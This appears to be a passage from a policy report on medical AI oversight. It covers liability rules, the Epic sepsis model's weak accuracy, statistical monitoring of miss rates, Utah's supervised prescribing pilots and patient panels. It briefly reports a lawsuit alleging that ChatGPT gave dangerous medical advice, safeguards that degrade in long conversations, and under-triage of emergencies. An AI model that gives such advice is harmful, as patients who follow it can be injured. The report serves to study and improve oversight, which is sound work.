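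Apart from Winters's own account, ArentFox Schiff reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations. It also cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a later product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Neither fact shows what caused Winters's embolism. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

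The complaint emphasizes an October 2025 change to OpenAI's usage rules. It alleges that the earlier rules barred people from using ChatGPT to give medical advice to others, and that the new ones also barred them from getting personal medical advice without a licensed professional. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. If so, ChatGPT could still give users the advice that the new rule barred them from getting. A company that relied on such a rule after an injury would be doing roughly what Hatherley fears.

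At least one earlier case made a claim similar to this lawsuit's, although The Next Web reports that the lawsuit was described as the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a May lawsuit by the family of a student who died after allegedly following advice about mixing drugs. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* report later lawsuits. Courts may not decide most of these claims. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, and a settlement can compensate a family without establishing whether a warning was adequate.

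### Does the threat of a lawsuit make care safer?

In theory, liability improves safety by making those who cause avoidable harm pay for it. But most injured patients never sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Suppose a software fault costs 50 patients $200,000 each. The total harm is $10 million, but if only one patient sues and wins, the developer pays $200,000. If fixing the fault cost $1 million, the developer would save money by leaving it alone.

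Insurance weakens the incentive further, because a doctor's premiums often depend more on speciality and location than on her own record. Texas also caps compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, so a retired woman who loses no earnings may struggle to find a lawyer for a complicated case about software.

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice liability and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Of the 20 studies that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. However, most of these studies compared somewhat stricter malpractice laws with somewhat looser ones, so they don't show what would happen without any liability, or if developers bore more of it.

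Some research does find that malpractice liability makes care safer. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable harm in hospitals rose after several states capped malpractice damages. In the 1980s, costly anaesthesia claims also helped persuade Harvard's hospitals and their insurer to adopt monitoring standards, and anaesthesia became much safer. Equipment and training improved in the same period, so lawsuits don't account for all of the gain, but the hospitals did learn from the claims which problems to look into.

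Liability can also encourage defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that protect the doctor more than they help the patient. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue. They received about 5% less intensive inpatient care than other patients, with no measurable harm to their health. AI could make defensive medicine worse because each flag leaves a record that a lawyer could later show to a jury. A radiologist may order another scan just to avoid explaining why she ignored the flag.

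### Making hospitals, developers or a common fund pay

Hospital liability, also called enterprise liability, would make the hospital pay for negligent care by anyone working there. American hospitals are already liable for their employees' negligence, but many of their doctors are independent contractors. The hospital usually chooses the software and decides how staff use it, and it can notice patterns that individual doctors miss. If five radiologists each overlook one tumour that the software failed to mark, each error looks like a personal lapse. A hospital that pays for all five has a reason to check whether the software is at fault.

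England offers a rough precedent, because NHS hospitals have covered negligence by their staff since 1990. Claims there are still expensive and avoidable errors are still common, so making the hospital pay does not ensure safety. Hospitals also can't retrain a developer's model, so hospital liability for AI would work better if they could recover some of the cost from developers. That would require limits on hold-harmless clauses or hospitals with enough bargaining power to refuse them.

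The European Union is shifting more liability to developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely.

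Warnings alone give developers little protection under the directive. According to its introductory text, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Contracts can't limit what the company owes an injured person under the directive. While a developer still controls the software, it can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale if the defect results from an update or the lack of one needed for safety.

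A European woman whose tumour was missed could still lose her case. Software that misses one cancer in ten is not necessarily defective, because the law entitles her only to reasonable safety. She would probably need evidence that the tool did worse than people could reasonably expect, either in general or in women like her. A radiologist's careless reading still falls under national law, not the directive. Older rules still apply to software already on the market, unless it is later changed enough to count as a new product.

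No-fault compensation would avoid much of this argument. In New Zealand, a public scheme pays patients for injuries caused by treatment, including a failure to diagnose, without requiring them to prove negligence. In return, patients generally can't sue for compensation. The woman would still have to show that the delay, and not just the ordinary course of her disease, made her worse, but she wouldn't have to show whether the software or the radiologist was more to blame. Such schemes can also spend less on lawyers. In a study of American malpractice claims, Studdert and colleagues (2006) found that administrative costs came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

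No-fault compensation may leave nobody in particular with a reason to improve. A fund could address this by charging for each tool according to its injury record. If a tool caused two injuries in every 10,000 scans and each injury cost $200,000, the charge would be $40 per scan. For a tool that caused one, it would be $20, and a hospital would notice the difference. In New Zealand, many patients who qualify for compensation never apply, especially older people and those from poorer areas, which suggests that such records would be incomplete.

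| Rule | Who pays first | What the woman would have to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American negligence | Doctor or clinic | Careless care that made her illness worse | Few injured patients sue |
| Hospital liability | Hospital | Negligent care by anyone working there, which made her illness worse | The hospital cannot repair the software |
| EU product liability | Developer | A defect that made her illness worse, sometimes with the help of a presumption | One missed cancer does not prove a defect |
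| No-fault compensation | Public or industry fund | An injury from treatment that qualifies under the scheme | Weak incentives unless charges follow harm |

Hospital liability combined with strong product liability seems most likely to reduce errors, because hospitals control how staff use the software and developers control how it works. A no-fault system would probably compensate more patients like her, and faster. Neither approach would depend much on whether she had signed a form. But she would still need to know that AI had read her scan so she could ask for the right records, and the clinic would need to have kept them. Without a record of which version of the software read her mammogram and what it marked, she might be unable to show that the software had failed.

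## Do testing, monitoring and incident reporting work better than disclosure?

Regulators, researchers and hospitals can look for faults across thousands of patients, and can do so earlier than lawsuits, which usually concern one injury long after it happened. They are therefore much more likely than a warned patient to notice that a tool is failing, and some of them can also restrict it or switch it off. But many hospitals do only part of this checking, and there is little evidence that several of the methods make patients safer.

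| Mechanism | Who does the checking | What it can reveal | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory clearance | The FDA, using the developer's evidence | Poor results in the developer's own studies | The company cannot sell the tool |
| Clinical trial | Researchers | Whether care is better with the tool than without it | Hospitals adopt or reject the tool |
| Silent trial | The hospital | Poor performance on its own patients, before staff rely on the tool | The hospital adjusts the tool or never turns it on |
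| Post-market monitoring | The hospital or developer | A decline after the tool has entered use | Repair, restriction or withdrawal |
| Incident reporting | Staff, patients and developers | A failure that somebody noticed | An investigation or recall |
| Patient panel | Trained patients | Problems with how a hospital plans to use a tool | Advice to the hospital's leaders |

### Testing before patients depend on a tool

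In the United States, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device, so a company needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the developer shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA can block software that did badly in the developer's studies, but those studies may not show how well the software will work in a hospital with different scanners and patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, cites an analysis which found that the FDA had authorised most AI devices based on retrospective studies at a single site, in which researchers ran the software on old records.

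The FDA does not review all clinical software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, broadly the kind that lets clinicians check the basis of a recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to leave more of this software unreviewed, including some that gives a clinician only one recommendation.

Hospitals may also get less information from developers. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a federal rule that required companies that make certified health-record software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping its requirements for such information. California's SB 503 will require something similar from January 2027, but only for hospitals and clinics in that state.

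A randomised trial gives much stronger evidence than a study of old records, because it measures the results of care and not just the software's output. If radiologists miss cancers because they trust the software too much, those misses count against the software. The Swedish mammography trial could therefore show that screening with AI found more cancers, even with the mistakes that radiologists and the software made. But it needed about 106,000 women, and few hospitals or developers could run a trial that large for every tool, let alone every new version.

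Silent trials are cheaper. The hospital runs the software on its current patients but hides the output from the staff treating them, and later compares the output with what happened. The patients face almost no extra risk, and the hospital learns whether the tool works with its own equipment and records, though not whether nurses will respond to the alerts.

Researchers seldom report silent trials. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an October 2026 editorial introducing a collection of studies, says that most of the studies did not address silent or prospective trials and that this is typical of the field.

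### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of outside testing exposing a poor tool involves the same kind of software that failed Mr Park. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although it had not gone through FDA clearance.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked its scores against almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says Epic had reported accuracy of 76% to 83% on the measure described earlier for tuberculosis software, where 50% is no better than guessing. The Michigan researchers got 63%. The model sent alerts about nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking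 in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

At these rates, about 180 patients would have alerts in 1,000 hospital stays. About 22 of them would have sepsis, and roughly 43 other patients with sepsis would get no alert.

None of these patients could have discovered the problem. A patient with a false alarm would have seen only a nurse coming to check on her, and a patient whom the model missed would have seen nothing unusual. The nurses would have known about the false alarms, but they could not have counted the missed cases without going back through the records. A notice that the hospital used AI to look for sepsis would not have changed this.

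Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results largely because they defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Because an alert is of little use by then, the Michigan team ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study. Singh thought the company's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not accuse it of miscalculating.

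Other hospitals got very different results with the same model. In the outside tests cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, accuracy ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, where alerts are needed more, and at those with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

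Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a widely accepted clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four American health systems. All four had used the old version for alerts and kept it running silently after they switched, which allowed a direct comparison. For the second row of the table, the researchers set each model to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

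| Result across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better everywhere, but when it was set to catch only 60% of cases, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The risk score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's setting. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis had met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, so the model had no reliable score for them. A hospital could find this out only by testing the tool on its own patients.

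The outside studies probably helped bring about the new version, since it addressed several of their criticisms. But the researchers could not make anyone use it. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The researchers also did not measure the better model's effect on deaths, so it is unclear how many lives it saves.

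### How many hospitals test their own tools?

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports on a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. Of those that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

Results from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey look better. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least some of it for accuracy, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after introducing it. However, only about 58% had done this post-introduction checking for all or most of their models. The 82% is not comparable with the earlier 61%, which counted only tests on a hospital's own data. The hospitals were also reporting on their own work, and one that had checked a single tool once could be counted in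 the 79%.

The hospitals that most need help seem least likely to test their AI models. In the 2023 results, local testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, other hospitals may lack the money or technical staff, underestimate the harm a model can do, or believe that testing isn't required. The threat of liability gives them some reason to test, but a weak one if few injured patients sue.

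A small rural hospital may therefore rely on a test that a large university hospital ran with different patients. Telling its own patients that it uses AI would not replace a local test, but it would cost less, which may be part of the appeal of disclosure laws.

### How a hospital can detect a change that no patient can see

A tool that passes a local test can still get worse later. Suppose the made-up mammography software, which misses 10% of cancers, begins to miss 15% after a clinic changes its scanners. A woman with cancer learns at most whether the software missed hers, and she can infer very little from that about whether it has deteriorated. If she had thought it as likely as not that the software had deteriorated, a miss should raise her estimate from 50% to only 60%, because 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.10) = 0.6. If the software found her cancer, her estimate should fall to about 49%.

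A hospital with 300 confirmed cancers would expect the software to miss 30 at the old rate and 45 at the new one. It has to decide how many misses are too many to put down to bad luck. The usual variation in the count, its standard deviation, is:

√(number of cases × miss rate × (1 − miss rate)) = √(300 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 5.2

So a count of 35 would not be surprising even if nothing had changed, but a count of 45 would be almost three standard deviations above what is expected. If the hospital investigates whenever it sees 40 or more misses, it has about a 4% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and about an 81% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The table shows how these chances depend on the number of cases, with the threshold set to keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

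| Confirmed cases | Expected misses at 10% | Expected misses at 15% | Misses that trigger an investigation | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 43% |
| 300 | 30 | 45 | 40 | 81% |
| 500 | 50 | 75 | 62 | 96% |

A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year finds only about 60 cancers, so it would need five years to reach 300. Five such clinics could get there in one year by combining their results, though they would still have to wait for the missed cancers to be diagnosed, which can take a year or two. Developers and national screening programmes are much better placed to do this than a single clinic because they can collect results from many places.

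A large hospital treats enough sepsis cases to monitor a sepsis tool on its own. In the study by Wong and colleagues, Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months, so it would collect 300 cases in less than a month. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, recorded 1,850 in a little over a year and would need about two months. Both would need more cases if the tool already missed 40% of them, as the Epic model did at the tested setting, because the number of misses would then vary more from month to month. A hospital would need roughly 600 cases to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%.

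The calculation assumes that the original miss rate was 10%, that one miss does not make another more likely, and that the mix of patients has not changed. If the hospital started to see more women with dense breasts, the miss rate could rise even if the software worked as before. That would still be worth knowing, but the remedy might be different. The calculation also assumes a single check. A clinic that ran a fresh test every month with a 4% chance of a false alarm would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so frequent checks need stricter thresholds.

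Most importantly, the hospital has to know about the cases the tool missed. Wong and colleagues could count sepsis only in patients who eventually had cultures taken and received antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody recognised would not appear in their figures. A hospital that relied on such records would overestimate how well its software detects sepsis, especially if its nurses missed the same patients as the software.

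### When a useful tool appears to get worse

Monitoring becomes harder when staff act on a prediction and prevent the event. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a model can then look less accurate because it is helping.

Suppose 100 patients would develop a dangerous complication without treatment. The software flags 90 of them and misses ten, so its miss rate is 10%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 33 of the complications. The hospital now records 67 complications, ten of which had no alert, and calculates a miss rate of 15%. The hospital was watching for such a rise, but the software has not changed, and more patients would be harmed if the hospital switched it off.

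In principle, the hospital can correct the figure by adding back the complications that the alerts prevented:

corrected miss rate = missed cases ÷ (recorded cases + prevented cases) = 10 ÷ (67 + 33) = 10%

Nobody can observe the complications a tool prevents, so Ansari and colleagues estimate their number from how many more patients receive treatment after the hospital introduces the tool and how well the treatment works. Their method gave the right answers in computer simulations, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and they have not shown that it works in a hospital. A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random group of patients, which gives a clean comparison but becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the tool and those patients could be worse off without it.

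A hospital can monitor software that finds existing disease more easily than software that predicts future events. Acting on a prediction may prevent the event, which makes it hard to tell whether the prediction was right. Mammography software has less of this problem because a radiologist who follows up on its mark can confirm whether the cancer is there.

There is plenty of advice on monitoring. *SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan in which a hospital reviews a model every quarter and revalidates it if the condition becomes more than 10% more or less common, or if accuracy falls below 72% on the measure used for the Epic model. Definite triggers like these are useful because they commit the hospital to a response in advance, before anyone has an interest in explaining the results away. But such plans seem to be rare. *Development and Validation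 of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI tools for health care came with a plan for monitoring after release, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes most clinical AI in use as never systematically re-evaluated. This is hard to reconcile with the 79% of hospitals that reported evaluation or monitoring, unless much of that work is occasional or informal.

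### Incident reports

Monitoring measures failures that the hospital already knows to look for. Even a single incident report may reveal a kind of failure nobody had anticipated. If Mr Park's nurse reported that the software had given no alert while he became seriously ill, an investigator might find that it works badly for patients with unusual vital signs. The hospital could then warn its staff about similar patients, even though the software's overall accuracy figures looked fine.

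Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals have similar duties. The FDA can investigate and press for a recall. This system does not cover software that falls outside the definition of a device.

Incident reports are a poor way to measure how often a tool fails. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a 2026 review of evidence on medical devices, lists under-reporting, incomplete information and late detection among the weaknesses of these reports. They also usually don't show how often the tool was used, and ten reports could be alarming after 1,000 scans but reassuring after a million.

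Hospital staff don't report most of the events that harm patients. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Often the staff had not thought the event needed reporting. If staff reported 14% of the software's misses in the example above, the hospital would get about four reports when the software missed 30 cancers and about six when it missed 45, a difference too small to show that the software had deteriorated.

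AI failures may be even less likely than other errors to appear in incident reports, because the person filling in the form has to know that software was involved. A nurse who receives no sepsis alert may think she overlooked the patient, and a radiologist who misses a tumour that the software failed to mark may record a human error. Disclosure could help a little, because a patient who knew that AI had written her visit note could mention it when reporting a mistake. But a form that automatically recorded which AI tools and versions were used in the patient's care would help the hospital more.

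### Hospital committees and accreditation

Somebody has to read these reports and act on them. In the 2024 hospital survey, 66% of the hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, and 74% made more than one group responsible. Several groups may notice more problems than one, but each can assume that another is checking. A committee is most useful if it can suspend a tool without the consent of the department that bought it.

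The Joint Commission, the main accreditation body for American hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up formal governance, test tools for risk and bias in their own setting, monitor them, train staff, protect data and tell patients about AI where appropriate. It also encourages them to report AI safety events confidentially to outside organisations, so that other hospitals can learn from them.

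The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital would not lose its accreditation just for ignoring it. It mostly lists sensible activities, and there seems to be no study comparing harm to patients at hospitals that follow it with harm at hospitals that do not. As with monitoring, there is reason to expect committees to work because they can see more cases than a patient can and have more power to respond, but this reasoning is not evidence that they do.

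### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah is trying another approach, in which a company's AI begins under close supervision and gets more freedom as doctors see more of its work. In October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets Nolla Health's app prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot has three stages of review.

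| Patients | What the physician does | What happens to a bad prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | The physician can stop it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day | The patient may already have started treatment |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample every week | The physician may never see it |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes several other safeguards. The app can choose only from topical treatments that doctors have approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne. These limits probably protect patients more than the reviews do, because they rule out the most dangerous mistakes however badly the AI performs.

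The early stages are too small to rule out rare errors. If the physician found no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If the true rate were one in 1,000 and each patient received one prescription, the chance of at least one dangerous prescription would be only about 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500. Those odds may be acceptable for acne cream but would not be for a drug that could kill someone.

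The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, there would be up to four disagreements in the first 100 patients, and the physician would need to record whether each was a harmless difference of opinion or a mistake. The reviewers may not be entirely independent, since one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. The physicians could also start to approve recommendations too readily, as clinicians did in the experiments on automation bias. Utah has added outside evaluators to its health care pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which could help with both problems.

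Unlike a notice, the pilot gives the state some control over the tool. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants permission for 12 months and is explicitly not an endorsement of the product. A user who is physically harmed can still seek legal remedies under laws that the agreement does not waive. The 2025 text of the state's law, in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, also allowed Utah to remove a company immediately for breaking the terms. But the state cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

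Utah's earlier pilot with a company called Doctronic, which began in January 2026, uses staged supervision for an AI that renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone, and after that about 10% get a random check. A harmful renewal in the later stage would therefore have about a 90% chance of not being randomly checked.

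About three months in, the state published an update, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, although the state thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet. A clinician still had to authorise every request at that point, so the good safety record does not show how the AI would perform without that check.

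Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state defended the pilot the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the board's letter. The dispute suggests that a staged trial needs an agreed rule for when to stop, because otherwise the people who approved the trial also decide whether objections to it are serious.

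Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill, which the state published in November 2026, that would define what counts as supervision. The bill distinguishes AI that only assists a clinician, AI that acts under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews its output, and AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review". A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for that patient before it reaches her. The acne app's first stage would probably meet that test and its later stages would not. The draft is stricter than California's AB 3030, which sets no standard for a clinician's review.

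### A chatbot with a doctor watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes even closer supervision in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. Another doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen.

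The researchers gave this supervisor four reasons to interrupt: a risk that the patient would harm herself or someone else, serious distress caused by the AI, possible clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop. After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The study also paused after the first ten patients so that staff could check that the supervision worked.

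Supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They added something three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were fairly safe. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The researchers also switched to a faster version of the underlying model after 50 conversations, so they tested each version on only about half of the patients. They expected little loss of quality, but monitoring is meant to check changes like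 this. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were safer than they would have been without AMIE.

The supervisors mattered partly because the next check was unreliable. Each patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys doctors completed (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read either. If a hospital removed the live supervisor because the patient would see a doctor anyway, it would be relying on a review that often does not happen. Keeping the supervisor would use up some of the doctors' time that these conversations are supposed to save.

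Proposals for staged supervision go well beyond these studies. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) suggest in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that AI should first only monitor and raise concerns, then make recommendations that people review, and finally take limited actions. It would advance to each new stage only after proving reliable. All three are affiliated with a health technology company, and their paper describes a framework, not a trial. Nobody appears to have compared staged introduction with ordinary introduction to see which harms fewer patients.

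### Patient panels

Patients can contribute more as a group than alone if they get enough information and time. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describes a panel of patients who help Stanford Health Care assess AI tools before it decides whether to use them. Members are paid and trained in the basics of AI. For each assessment, a small group gets a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, why staff want it, how well it is known to perform, and how it might affect patients and staff. The group then has a moderated discussion of possible problems, and the whole panel can suggest changes to the ethics team's report.

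This is still disclosure, but it goes to people who are not ill in bed or about to have a scan. They can ask questions, compare tools and object before any patient is affected. They also learn how well the tools perform, which the Texas form does not include.

The panel began with ten volunteers in 2024 and had recruited 14 by April 2026. Mello, who co-directs the laboratory that runs the panel, found after a year that patients gave useful advice without delaying the assessments, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026). People who have spent a lot of time in the hospital could point out problems in the routines that a new tool would become part of. For example, a patient might notice that an automated message would reach people on a Friday evening, when nobody could answer their questions.

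Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* also describes patients as helping to reshape decisions about proposed tools. But these accounts come from Stanford itself and do not show that the panel has prevented any harm. The panel only advises hospital leaders, who can decline its advice. It also can't detect a rise in the miss rate through discussion, but it could insist that somebody measure the rate and report back, which might be its most valuable contribution.

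Patients may also put too much faith in the wrong safeguard. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals on what the hospital should reveal about its AI. The participants were clinicians, software developers, administrators, students, four patient partners and a few others. Human review of automated decisions was the most important requirement, chosen by 84% of participants. But doctors often fail to catch an AI's mistakes. A panel that knew this might ask for the results of the review, not just confirmation that it takes place.

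Workshop participants considered 151 proposed ways of making AI more transparent and accepted 79 without changes. They wanted more transparency for tools that recommend treatment than for those that only provide information. The researchers present the workshops as a method for other hospitals to try. The workshops did not test whether the resulting measures improve patients' health, and the researchers would like randomised trials to test this.

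### Public registers

A public register lists the AI tools an organisation uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals, publishes an inventory of its AI. The FDA publishes a list of AI devices it has authorised, but a patient can't use it to find out whether her hospital has bought one. Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies will have to register their use of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as those that triage emergency patients. This requirement doesn't cover most AI tools that read medical images.

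A register that listed only product names would not be much better than a notice. It would be more useful if it also gave each tool's version, the date of the last test on local patients, the results, and any decision to restrict or withdraw the tool. Few patients would read it, but other people could act on it. A journalist or patient group could have used such a register in 2025 to find the organisations still running the first version of the Epic sepsis model and ask why they had not replaced it. A regulator could look for hospitals that had not tested a tool for years.

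A register could also make a hospital that tested carefully and published a 15% miss rate look worse than one that had never tested. Hospitals with sicker patients would tend to have worse figures even with the same software. The register would need to show which hospitals had not tested, and to compare hospitals with similar patients. No study appears to have shown that a public register has led a hospital to repair or withdraw a medical AI tool.
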